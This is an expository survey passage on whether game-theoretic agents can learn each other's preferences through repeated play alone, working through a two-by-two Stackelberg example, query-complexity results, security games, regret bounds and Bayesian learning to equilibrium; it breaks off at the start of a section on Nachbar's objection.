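# Whether Agents Can Learn Each Other's Preferences Through Interaction Alone

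## The question and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Much of it assumes that the parties know one another's preferences, but often they do not. A shop that sells to the same customer every week does not know the most he would pay. A security service that patrols an airport does not know which targets its opponents value. Both do have a record of behaviour, such as the prices at which the customer bought or walked away and the gates that attackers tried or left alone.

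How much can such a record reveal, and can a party that starts out ignorant end up doing as well as if it had known? *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) asks whether players can do so "through repeated interactions alone". The word "alone" rules out most of the ways people ordinarily find out what others want.

### What "interaction alone" rules out

The usual way to learn someone's preferences is to ask. Agents learning through interaction alone can't do this, because they exchange no messages and express themselves only through their moves. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds this restriction into its model and treats a player who reports his preferences directly as a separate case, for comparison. Even a direct report might not reveal much, because a customer who expects the shop to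 act on his answer, for example, has a reason to understate what he would pay.

The question also excludes contracts. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), one player can promise the other payments that depend on the game's outcome. These promises change what the other player stands to gain, so his choices reflect the payment as well as his original preferences.

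An outside signal is information about the other player's preferences that does not come from his play, such as a leaked memo or a market survey. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give each signal a precision between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to learning from interaction alone. A signal of precision 0.9 gives the true game with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives one drawn at random from the possible games, and the player who receives it cannot tell which has happened.

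Data on similar people are harder to exclude. Many models give the uninformed player a prior, which is a probability for each set of preferences the other player might have. Albert and colleagues say this prior may come from watching a population of such players. A shopkeeper with sales records for ten thousand other customers knows a good deal about the next one before that customer walks in. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) has a stricter set-up, in which a player knows nothing about the other's payoffs and can only fix a strategy and watch the response. A positive result that relies on a prior is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that interaction alone can reveal preferences than a result that doesn't.

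After these exclusions, a player can learn only from the actions both sides have taken and from her own payoffs so far.

### Predicting, identifying and earning

"Learning someone's preferences" can mean at least three different things, and a player can manage one of them without the others.

An agent may learn to predict what another will do without identifying the other's preferences. A shop that has sold a customer the same item for £5 every week can forecast next week's sale with some confidence. But it can't tell whether he values the item at £6 or £50, because he would have bought it every week in either case. Identifying his preferences means narrowing the possibilities down to the true one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define identification as a sequence of beliefs that ends up placing all its weight on the game the players are really in.

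Earning is the most demanding of the three in some settings and the least demanding in others. A player succeeds in this sense if she earns as much as she would have if she had known the other's preferences from the start. Sometimes that takes very little knowledge. If the shop can charge only £5 or £10, it only needs to learn whether the customer would pay £10. At other times, learning the other's preferences doesn't help a player earn more. Suppose the shop will permanently raise its price once the customer pays £20. A customer who values the item at £30 and understands this may refuse to pay £20, so to sell to him the shop may have to promise not to use what it learns from the purchase.

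For this reason, Albert and colleagues require more than identification for success. They say a player "learns effectively" only if she both treats at least two kinds of opponent differently because of what they did earlier and earns more in total than she would have with the best unchanging strategy.

### A game with one unknown number

The following game is small enough to calculate by hand. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

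| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, a | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) uses this game with a equal to 1. Here a can be any positive number. It measures how much the follower likes Up-Left, on a scale where Down-Right is worth 1 to him. Only the follower knows a, but both players know everything else in the table.

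Game theorists call the number a the follower's type. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea of a type in the late 1960s. A player's type is one of the sets of preferences he might have, and only he knows which one is his. The leader might believe, for example, that a is equally likely to be 1 or 3. In most of the work on this question, the type stays the same every time the players meet. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) concerns a follower whose type changes from round to round. The leader can then learn how common each type is, which is a fact about a population more than about anyone's preferences.

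Suppose first that the two play once and move simultaneously. A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other is doing. Up is the leader's best response to either action, since it gives her 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The follower can work this out, and his best response to Up is Left. Up-Left is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The leader gets 2, and she does not need to know a to reach this outcome, because it is the same for any positive a.

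### The Stackelberg value

Now suppose the leader first commits to a strategy that she can't change and the follower can see. If she commits to Down, he plays Right, because that gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 3.

She can do better still by mixing. Say that she plays Up with probability p and Down otherwise. Left then brings the follower a × p on average, and Right brings him 1 − p. He plays Right as long as 1 − p is at least a × p, which is to say as long as p is at most 1/(1+a). While he plays Right, she earns 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. So she wants p as high as it will go without tipping him over to Left, and the best choice is exactly 1/(1+a). Her payoff is then

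3 + 1/(1+a),

which comes to 3.5 when a is 1 and she plays Up half the time.

This is her Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by committing to a strategy when the follower best responds. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm able to commit to a production quantity has an advantage over its rival. At p = 1/(1+a) the follower is indifferent between his two actions, and the definition breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Letchford and colleagues adopt this convention because without it the leader would have no best strategy. She could get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it.

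The same steps work in larger games. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds her best strategy among those that make that action his best response, then picks the strategy with the highest payoff. In the example, her best strategy that leads him to play Left is to always play Up, which gives her a payoff of 2. She can get more when he plays Right, so she chooses the strategy that leads him to do so. The follower's payoffs matter only for working out which strategies lead to which action, and this is the only step the leader cannot carry out without knowing a.

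The commitment must meet two easily overlooked conditions. Conitzer (2016) discusses both in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, using the a = 1 version of this game but with all the leader's payoffs one lower. First, the commitment has to be binding. If the leader merely announces that she will play Down, she still gains 1 by playing Up instead, and the follower, who can see this, plays Left. Second, the follower must know the probabilities she commits to, but not the outcome of the draw, before he moves. If she tossed a fair coin and he saw the result first, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and she would average 2.5 instead of 3.5.

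Airport security comes close to meeting both conditions. Letchford and colleagues mention ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport that chooses at random where to put road checkpoints and dog patrols. An attacker who watches for long enough may learn the odds, but not where tomorrow's checkpoint will be. This kind of commitment is compatible with interaction alone, because the follower learns the leader's plan from it but nothing about the leader's preferences.

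The Stackelberg value is the natural benchmark for what a leader who repeats one strategy gains from knowing the follower's preferences, and most of the theorems on this question use it. A leader can sometimes beat it. In a two-round game given by Albert and colleagues, she does so by promising to reward the follower in the second round for what he does in the first.

### What ignorance of a costs

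The table below gives the best p for four values of a, each player's payoff at that p, and what happens to a leader who plays p = 0.5 because she assumes a = 1.

| True a | Best p | Leader's Stackelberg value | Follower's payoff at that p | Leader's payoff at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

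Underestimating a hurts the leader much more than overestimating it. If her guess is too high, she plays Up too seldom and loses a little. For example, playing p = 0.25 against a follower with a = 1 gives her 3.25 instead of 3.5. If her guess is too low, the follower switches to Left and her payoff falls to 1.5, which is less than the 2 she would have had without the power to commit.

Playing only Down earns her 3 against every type, so knowing a would let her earn 1/(1+a) more than this safe payoff. If she thinks a = 1 and a = 3 are equally likely and plays only once, her best choice is p = 0.25, which guarantees her 3.25. Knowing the type in advance would earn her 3.375 on average. She should risk p = 0.5 only if she thinks the probability of a = 1 is at least 7/8.

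### Playing it again and again

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game, such as the one above, for many rounds, and the type stays fixed. Theorists usually look at the average payoff per round as the number of rounds grows without limit, so a finite period of experiment doesn't affect the result, even if it lowers payoffs while it lasts. This standard makes learning look easier than it may be in practice. A leader who needs a thousand rounds to find the right p counts as a quick learner, even though they would have learnt nothing useful by the end of a fifty-round game.

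She can learn something from each round. Suppose she commits to p = 0.4. Right is worth 0.6 to the follower and Left is worth 0.4 × a, so he prefers Right if a is below 1.5 and Left if it is above. If he plays Right, she can apparently conclude that a is at most 1.5.

The inference holds for a myopic follower, who chooses what is best for him this round and ignores later rounds. A far-sighted follower maximises his total over all rounds, so he considers what his action will teach the leader. Suppose his a is 1. At p = 0.4 he would get 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left, so playing Left loses him 0.2 that round. But a leader who assumes he is myopic will conclude that a is at least 1.5, and she will not go above p = 0.4 again. He then earns at least 0.6 a round, compared with the 0.5 he would get from an informed leader, and recovers his loss within two more rounds.

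Letchford and colleagues recognize the difficulty but avoid it by assuming either that the follower is myopic or that a new follower with the same payoffs arrives each round. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) instead study which false payoffs a follower who wants to deceive the leader should act out.

What the players can learn also depends on what they see. With full feedback, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define it, each player sees after every round which strategies both sides used and what payoff she received. With bandit feedback, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", she sees only her own strategy and payoff. The difference doesn't matter to the leader in the example game because her four payoffs are all different. If she plays Up and receives 4, she can infer that the follower played Right. But if her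 payoff from Down were 3 whatever he did, she would learn nothing about him from playing Down under bandit feedback. She does not see his payoffs under either kind of feedback.

### Regret and swap regret

Some players follow a rule that adjusts their play based on past results, rather than best responding to the current round or planning ahead. Theorists judge these rules by their regret. A player's regret is the total he would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the other side actually did, minus the total he did earn. Suppose the leader plays Up in seven rounds out of ten and Down in three, and a follower with a = 1 plays Right throughout. He earns 3. Playing Left throughout would have earned him 7, so his regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. A rule is no-regret if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does.

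Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. With two actions, a no-regret rule also has no swap regret, so an example needs three. For example, a commuter takes the bus, the train and the bicycle for ten days each, with payoffs of 1 per day for the bus and 3 per day for each of the others, a total of 70. The train would have given a payoff of 2 on each bus day and nothing on the bicycle days, when it was not running. Taking the train every day would therefore have given him 50, and suppose that taking the bus or the bicycle every day would have given him less. He has no regret, but replacing every bus ride with the train would have given him 80, so his swap regret is 10. A no-swap-regret rule brings swap regret per round down to zero as well.

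Regret takes the other side's past moves as given, so a leader with less regret can also earn less. In the example game, a leader who always plays Up against a follower who plays Left has no regret and earns 2. A leader who commits to p = 0.5 against a follower with a = 1 earns 3.5 and has a regret of 0.5 a round, because she would have earned 4 by playing Up against the same Right moves. However, he played Right only because she did not always play Up, so she could not actually have earned 4 that way.

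A follower who uses a learning rule is also harder to query than a myopic one. A myopic follower's response does not depend on earlier rounds, but a learner's does, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains. A leader who wants to test a new strategy may therefore need many rounds to shift the average that the learner reacts to. If both sides are learning, neither faces a stable opponent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a learning algorithm can treat the other players as a fixed part of its environment if their behaviour is fixed, but not if they are also learning.

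### Four views

The leader in the example needs to know a to set p correctly. There are four main views on how playing the game can help a player in her position.

The most optimistic view is that if the follower best responds in every round, the leader will eventually learn her best commitment from his replies. Another view is that the players don't need to learn each other's payoffs, because they can reach equilibrium with each knowing only its own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues hold that an information gap between two equally far-sighted players can persist however long they play. Albert and colleagues hold that the leader usually benefits from learning, even against a far-sighted follower, when she can commit in advance to how she will respond to what she learns.

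## The view that enough rounds suffice against a best-responding follower

In each round, the leader commits to a strategy and a myopic follower plays his best response, which reveals something true about his payoffs even if he doesn't intend it to. The leader also controls the choice he faces, because her commitment affects how much each of his actions is worth to him. Computer scientists call such a round a query. The case for this view consists mainly of theorems about how many queries a leader needs before she can play as well as if she had known his payoffs from the start.

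### Ten rounds in the example game

In the example game, the follower plays Right if the leader's probability p of playing Up is at most 1/(1+a), and Left otherwise. The leader doesn't know this threshold, but she can find it by repeated halving. She starts with p = 0.5. If he replies Right, the threshold is at least 0.5, and if he replies Left, it is lower. She then tries the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The table shows her search against a follower with a = 2, whose threshold is 1/3.

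| Round | p | Reply | Threshold must lie between | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Left | 0 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Right | 0.25 and 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Left | 0.25 and 0.375 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | Right | 0.3125 and 0.375 | 3.3125 |
| 5 | 0.3438 | Left | 0.3125 and 0.3438 | 1.3438 |
| 10 | 0.3330 | Right | 0.3330 and 0.3340 | 3.3330 |

After ten rounds the remaining interval is 1/1024 wide, and she plays its lower end from then on. Her payoff rises one for one with p while he plays Right, so she loses less than 0.001 a round compared with an informed leader.

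She earns less while she searches. Over the ten rounds she earns 23.4, while an informed leader would have earned 33.3 and a leader who always played Down would have earned 30. She needs about 20 more rounds to overtake the leader who always plays Down. But she loses less than 2 on each query, so the loss hardly matters in a long game. Over a million rounds, an informed leader would earn more than three million. In the same game, she can halve the interval 20 times and lose less than 40 in total, and the remaining error reduces her earnings by less than 1 over all the rounds that follow.

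She may do this well and still know little about a. If a is 2,000, for example, the follower plays Left in all ten rounds, and she learns only that a is above 1,023. That is enough, because the threshold is then so close to zero that she can play Down for the rest of the game and lose almost nothing.

Halving uses few queries, but it doesn't always minimize the leader's losses while she learns. She loses nearly 2 each time the follower replies Left, but only the distance between p and the threshold when the follower replies Right. She could instead raise p from zero in steps of 0.05 until the follower switches. Against a = 2, she loses 2.9 over the seven rounds this takes, then settles at p = 0.3 and loses 0.033 a round. Her total loss is smaller than with halving in any game shorter than about 218 rounds. The theorems below mostly count queries, so they are more useful for judging whether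 the leader can learn than whether she should.

### Regions and boundaries

Letchford and colleagues extend the halving search to games with any number of actions. They illustrate the geometry with a game in which the leader chooses Up, Middle or Down and the follower chooses Left, Centre or Right. The follower gets 1 for playing Left against Up, Centre against Middle or Right against Down, and nothing otherwise, so his best response is the action that matches the leader's most likely one. The leader gets 4 from Middle-Left, 1 from Up-Centre, Down-Centre and Down-Right, and nothing from the rest.

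Her possible strategies form a triangle, with one corner for each action and the mixtures in between. His best replies divide the triangle into three regions that meet in the middle, where she plays each action a third of the time. Her best strategy is to play Up and Middle half the time each. He is then indifferent between Left and Centre and breaks the tie in her favour by playing Left, so she averages 2. She can average at most 2/3 when he plays Centre and 1 when he plays Right.

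In every such game, the regions are convex, meaning they have no dents or holes. This is because the follower's payoff from an action is an average weighted by the leader's probabilities, so if Left is his best response to two of her strategies, it is also his best response to any mixture of them. Two neighbouring regions meet where their actions give him equal payoffs, and this boundary is always flat. It is a point in the two-by-two game, a line in the triangle, and a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane) in larger games. These boundaries are all the leader needs to compute her best commitment, though they don't fully determine his payoffs.

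Letchford and colleagues' algorithm finds them in stages. The leader first tries random strategies until she has seen each of the follower's actions. She then keeps an overestimate of each action's region, initially the whole triangle. As long as two overestimates overlap, she is missing a boundary. She picks a strategy in the overlap and observes the reply, which must differ from at least one of the two actions. That gives her two strategies with different replies, and repeatedly halving the line between them leads to a point on a boundary. To find the boundary's direction, she draws a very small triangle around the point and repeats the halving along the sides that cross the boundary. Two crossing points determine the line, though larger games need more. She then trims the overestimates and looks for another overlap.

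She chooses the query from the overlap because the line between a known Left strategy and a known Right strategy might run through the region for Centre. If it did, halving that line would lead her to a boundary she had already located.

Let m be the number of leader actions, n the number of follower actions, and L the number of binary digits needed to write the solution exactly. The algorithm needs on the order of

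F × n log n + m × n² × L

queries, where F is 1 divided by the share of the triangle (or its larger equivalent) that the smallest region occupies. The second term covers the halving, and it is modest. With three actions each and L = 10 it comes to 270, before a constant factor. L appears because each halving settles one more binary digit. If the leader knew that a was a whole number from 1 to 9, for instance, only nine thresholds would be possible and four queries would find the right one.

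A leader who has a complete list of the possible follower types does not need the geometry. Letchford and colleagues point out that she can play the best commitment for each type once and then keep the one that earned her most. With five types, this takes five rounds. The commitment for the follower's true type earns her the Stackelberg value, which no other commitment can beat.

### When the number of queries explodes

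The first term of the formula, F × n log n, can be very large. Random tries find a region quickly only if the region is large, and Letchford and colleagues assume that the leader can ignore regions below a certain size. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) shows that without this assumption, F grows like 2 to the power m × L in the worst case, which is about a million for a leader with two actions and payoffs of ten binary digits.

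Their remedy is to look for hidden actions only at corners. If the follower in the example game has a third action that is his best response only when p lies in a band 0.001 wide, random tries would need about a thousand rounds to hit the band. But his payoff from each action is linear in p, so if the third action beats both Left and Right anywhere, it must beat them at p = 0, at p = 1 or at the point where Left and Right give him equal payoffs. The leader has only these three points to check. In larger games she checks every corner of each region she has mapped so far, and either finds a new action or confirms that the map is right.

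The number of queries then depends on the number of corners, which is at most n times the number of ways to choose m things from m + n. This limit is 660 for a leader with two actions and a follower with ten, and about 1.8 million if both have ten. It stays manageable if either player has few actions but grows exponentially when both have many.

No better algorithm can avoid this. Peng and colleagues construct a game in which one follower action is a best response only in a tiny region, and the leader earns far more from that action than from any other. The region has one possible place for each way of choosing half of the leader's actions. These places don't overlap, and outside the region the follower behaves as if the action did not exist, so each query rules out at most one place. A leader with 10 actions has 252 places to check, one with 20 has 184,756, and one with 40 has about 138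 billion. Even though the follower answers every query honestly, a leader with many actions can't find the region in any reasonable time.

*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* confirms this picture but finds gaps in the argument for its positive half. Peng and colleagues assume that when several actions tie at a corner, the follower breaks the tie in whatever way the algorithm needs, but a real follower has no reason to do so. Their search can fail because halving sometimes ends at the edge of the triangle, where there is no room to draw a small triangle around the point. They also don't limit the number of digits in the leader's random strategies. A strategy with very many digits can lie so close to a boundary that a single halving search takes on the order of 2^L queries for L-digit payoffs, or over four billion when L is 32.

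The 2024 algorithm fixes all of these problems. It queries a strategy slightly inside the region instead of at the corner, so ties don't matter. It also draws random strategies written with a limited number of digits, which keeps each search short but has to be balanced against the probability that the algorithm finishes at all. The number of queries is still exponential in the smaller of m and n, which is unavoidable given Peng and colleagues' lower bound.

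### Security games

A defender who has to guard 10 of 50 gates can place her guards in about 10 billion ways. If each of these counts as an action, the bounds above are of no use to her. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2015) shows that she can still learn quickly. An attacker's gain from a gate depends only on how likely that gate is to be guarded, so fifty probabilities describe everything about her strategy that matters to him.

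Their method comes from their earlier paper, *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014). For each gate, the defender looks for the best strategy among those that lead the attacker to choose that gate, without mapping the boundaries. She only needs to know whether a given strategy leads the attacker there, which she finds out by playing it. A guided random walk then takes her towards the best strategy in the region.

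She still needs a strategy in each region to start from, and with 50 probabilities to set, random tries could take exponentially long to find one. Blum and colleagues avoid this problem by observing that guarding a gate can't help her if the attacker ignores it when it's unguarded, even as she guards the other gates more heavily. So she guards only gates that he has already attacked. If this drives him to a new gate, she has a starting point for that gate, and if it doesn't, she has found her best strategy. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of gates and grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy she wants.

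Peng and colleagues reduce the number of attacks needed from about n^6.5 × L to n³ × L, where n is now the number of targets. For ten targets, that is a factor of roughly 3,000, ignoring constants. A defender who has to suffer each attack may care more about the damage they do than about how many there are.

Blum and colleagues give an example in which she should refuse to learn for this reason. She can guard one of two targets. She loses a very large amount, say 1,000, if an attack on the first succeeds, and 1 if an attack on the second does. The attacker is equally likely to be either of two types. Type A values the first target at 2 and the second at 1, and type B values both at 1. If she guards the first target with probability 2/3, both types attack the second, so she loses 2/3 a round on average and learns nothing. If she guards it with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, she learns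 which type she faces, because only type A would then attack the first target. But her expected loss in that round is at least 333 if he is type A, and if he is type B, knowing this reduces her loss by only 1/6 in each later round. The test is therefore worth making only if she expects at least about 2,000 more rounds.

Enough rounds do suffice in this game, but playing them may take longer than the defender stays in her job. Letchford and colleagues concede that losses during the learning phase may be too high in real security work, and they think the method is better suited to electronic commerce.

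### When the follower changes from round to round

So far, every query has gone to a follower with the same preferences, but a shop or an airport usually deals with different people each day. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies the hardest version of this case, in which an adversary picks each day's attacker from a list of types. The defender knows the list and what each type wants, but not which type will come next.

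The leader can no longer hope to match her Stackelberg value against each attacker, so the benchmark is the best single strategy she could have used throughout. Her shortfall against it is a form of regret. Unlike ordinary regret, it accounts for how each attacker would have responded to that strategy, and so includes the influence she gains by committing.

If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, she can work out what he would have done against any strategy. Her regret then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. If she sees only which target he attacked, Balcan and colleagues' bound on her regret grows with T to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, these rates give an average regret of 0.001 and 0.01 per round, ignoring factors that depend on the number of targets and types. Both figures depend on having a limited list of possible attacker types. Without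 that limit, her regret can grow in proportion to T, so her average regret per round may never approach zero.

Learning is easier if each follower's type is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the leader knows what each type wants, she can learn how common the types are from actions alone. In the example game, suppose that some followers have a = 1 and the rest have a = 3. At p = 0.4 the first group plays Right and the second plays Left, so she can learn the share of followers with a = 3 from the share of Left replies. She can then work out whether p = 0.5 or p = 0.25 will earn her more. Letchford and colleagues prove that a similar comparison works in general. The leader plays one strategy on each side of a boundary where only one type changes its reply, and the change in the frequency of replies equals that type's share.

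*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a leader who faces several followers at once. Ten followers with two possible types each can produce 1,024 combinations of types, but many combinations of replies never occur. For a fixed number of leader actions, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of followers. The leader's regret grows with the square root of T whether she sees the followers' types or only their actions, though seeing only actions multiplies it by a factor that can be very large if she has many actions of her own. The paper also proves that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the square root of T.

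In all of these results, the leader knows what each possible type of follower wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* drops that assumption, and the answer then depends on what she observes. If she sees only actions, there are games with just a few actions and types in which any algorithm's regret reaches the order of 2^(2L) within about that many rounds, where L is the number of bits used to store each payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about 2^64 rounds, which would take more than 500,000 years at a million rounds a second.

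A simple case shows why halving fails here. Suppose the follower is equally likely to be either of two types. The first plays A when p is below some threshold and B when it is above, and the second does the reverse. In a very narrow band around the threshold, both play C, the only action that earns the leader anything. Against either type alone, she would see the follower switch between A and B and could close in on the band. Against the mixture, she sees A and B equally often on both sides of the band, so she can't tell whether to raise or lower p.

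The theorem is weaker than the paper's summary, which calls no-regret learning from actions alone "unattainable". The theorem covers games of about 2 to the power 2L rounds and does not rule out success in much longer games. In practice, the difference is slight.

The result is different if the leader also sees each follower's type. She doesn't need to know what each type wants, only which followers share a type. In each stage of the paper's algorithm, the leader estimates how common the types are, sets aside those too rare to matter yet, and maps the regions of the others with the methods for a single follower. She then discards the commitments that are clearly worse and doubles the accuracy for the next stage. Her regret grows with the square root of T, although it can still be exponential in the number of her actions.

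| Source | How types arrive | Leader knows each type's payoffs | Leader sees | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | Adversary picks | Yes | Types | √T |
| Balcan and colleagues | Adversary picks | Yes | Actions only | T^(2/3) |
| Personnat and colleagues | Random draw | Yes | Types | √T |
| Personnat and colleagues | Random draw | Yes | Actions only | √T, with a larger factor |
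| *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* | Random draw | No | Types | √T |
| *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* | Random draw | No | Actions only | In the worst case, on the order of 2^(2L) after about 2^(2L) rounds |

Only the last row meets the strict definition of interaction alone. A type label, such as a loyalty card showing a customer's group, is an outside signal, and so is a list of what each possible type wants. The leader needs neither when it faces a single follower whose preferences stay the same.

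### The assumption that the follower ignores the future

Every theorem in this section assumes a myopic follower. Albert and colleagues conclude that this line of work doesn't address learning against strategic opponents. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue that the work compares a leader who plans with a follower who doesn't. When the leader does well, it is unclear whether the cause is her algorithm or the follower's lack of foresight.

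Halving is especially vulnerable to this objection because it never returns to the half it has discarded, so a single false reply in the first round can mislead the leader for the rest of the game. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that a long-lived follower may choose an action that is worse for it now in order to mislead the leader, and they design algorithms that tolerate some false replies.

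The usual defence is that some real followers have no reason to look ahead. A follower who plays only one round, as in one version of Letchford and colleagues' set-up, cannot benefit later from misleading the leader. Personnat and colleagues say that followers also pursue immediate gain on online platforms and in security. The platform example is convincing, because one customer among ten thousand has almost no effect on next month's price and may as well buy whenever the item is worth more to him than it costs. Security is more doubtful, since an organisation that plans several attacks has good reason to consider what the defender will learn from the first.

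Even where the defence works, numerous and anonymous followers usually want different things. This puts the leader in the setting with redrawn types, where actions alone may teach her almost nothing. Some of these games are easier. A shop can try twenty prices, count its sales at each and keep the most profitable, without knowing anything about individual customers. But the results on learning quickly against an unknown follower require every reply to reflect the same preferences. Unless a crowd of newcomers happens to share those preferences, the replies come from one person, who has time to notice that the leader is adjusting to his answers and a reason to change them.

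## The view that players can reach equilibrium knowing only their own payoffs

A leader who searches for her best commitment needs the follower to reply honestly. Other work in game theory involves no such search. The players move simultaneously, know only their own payoffs, and adjust to what they see the others do. According to this work, their play can still converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In the example game without commitment, the only Nash equilibrium is Up-Left, and the follower can reach it without knowing the leader's payoffs. He may begin with Right, but after seeing her play Up a few times he will switch to Left. The leader has learnt almost nothing about him, because a follower of any type would have ended up doing the same. Players can therefore reach equilibrium without learning each other's preferences, and most of the results behind this view guarantee only that they reach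 equilibrium.

### Players who update their beliefs

The early results assume players who reason very well. Jordan (1990), in *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games*, studies players who each know their own payoffs and share a prior about everyone else's. In each round they play an equilibrium of the game given their current beliefs, then observe one another's strategies and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Jordan proves that if one player's payoffs carry no information about another's, the players' expectations about one another's strategies converge, with probability one, to the set of Nash equilibria of the real game. If the prior is also spread evenly enough over the possible payoffs, this holds for every game.

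Jordan assumes that players are myopic, share a prior, and are already in equilibrium given what they believe. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, drop all three assumptions. Each of their players starts with private beliefs about the strategies the others will follow in the repeated game, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever maximises her total payoff, with later rounds discounted. The only condition linking these beliefs to actual play, known as a grain of truth, is that each player must give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

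Kalai and Lehrer conclude that the players will eventually predict the course of play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, states this result precisely. A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by changing her own strategy. For any ε above zero, there is almost surely a round after which the probabilities of all future events are within ε of those under some ε-equilibrium. That equilibrium may change from round to round, since players may rotate among several.

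The proof combines two ideas. The first is that a player who gives the truth some probability can make only a limited number of bad forecasts. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to the theory that his opponent will always play Up, and the theory is true. He must then give any run of Ups, however long, a probability of at least 1%. Each time he thinks Up is no more likely than Down and Up occurs, the probability of the run falls by at least half, and it can't halve more than six times without dropping below 1%. So he can make at most six forecasts that bad, whatever he believes with the other 99%. Similar reasoning limits smaller errors and covers opponents who randomise. The second idea is that once all the players' forecasts are nearly right, each is choosing a best response to something close to what the others will do, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

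This kind of learning can be slow. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), the error in near-term forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of rounds, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. At that rate, cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Levy also shows that players who reach approximate equilibrium may never reach exact equilibrium. In his six-player example, two players occasionally switch to an action that leaves the other four in a game where each should play each of two actions half the time. The four slightly overestimate the chance that one of the two won't switch, and an error of 0.001 in this belief shifts their own probabilities by 0.1. The errors shrink fast enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but the shifts in play shrink so slowly that someone with the whole infinite record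 could distinguish the play from any exact equilibrium. This is a narrow exception, because the example needs very special payoffs and Levy leaves open whether it can arise with two players.

Kalai and Lehrer derive a corollary for players who don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose each player's type comes from a list, everyone knows how likely each type is, and the players start in an equilibrium of this larger game. Each player then gives positive probability to the other's true type, and so to the strategy that type uses, so their beliefs contain the grain of truth from the start. Their play approaches an approximate equilibrium of the real game, as if they knew each other's payoffs, even if they never learn them.

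The players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may look nothing like an equilibrium of a single round. Patient players can sustain many different outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates, and the theorem doesn't predict which one they will reach.

### False beliefs that nothing contradicts

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict what happens, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. A player can therefore hold a false belief about an action nobody takes, and that belief may be why nobody takes it.

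In the version of the example game where the leader commits to a probability p of playing Up, suppose that the follower is myopic and has a = 1. The leader thinks there is a 95% chance that a is 9 and a 5% chance that it is 1. At p = 0.1 she expects him to play Right in either case, and he does, so she earns 3.1. She could test p = 0.5 instead. If a is 9, she would earn 1.6 less in that round, and if a is 1, she would earn 0.4 more in that round and every later one. Given her beliefs, she should run the test only if she expects at least 76 more rounds. A leader who values each round 2% less than the one before treats the whole future as worth only 50 rounds, so she will play p = 0.1 forever.

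She predicts every reply correctly, and she gave the truth a 5% chance at the start, as the theorem requires. Yet she still thinks a is probably 9, and she earns 3.1 a round when she could earn 3.5. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in 1993 for outcomes of this kind. Each player does what is best given her beliefs, which are right about everything she observes but may be wrong about the rest.

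This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because the same behaviour is also part of a Nash equilibrium in which the follower would answer any p above 0.1 with Left. With a = 1, he would lose by doing so whenever p is below 0.5, but he never has to, because the leader never goes above 0.1. An outsider watching them play could not tell whether the threat was real or the leader had only imagined it.

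### Nachbar's objection

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the grain of truth condition is hard to meet, even though it looks weak. Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) and Foster and Young both explain his point with players who believe that their opponent plays each action with a fixed probability.

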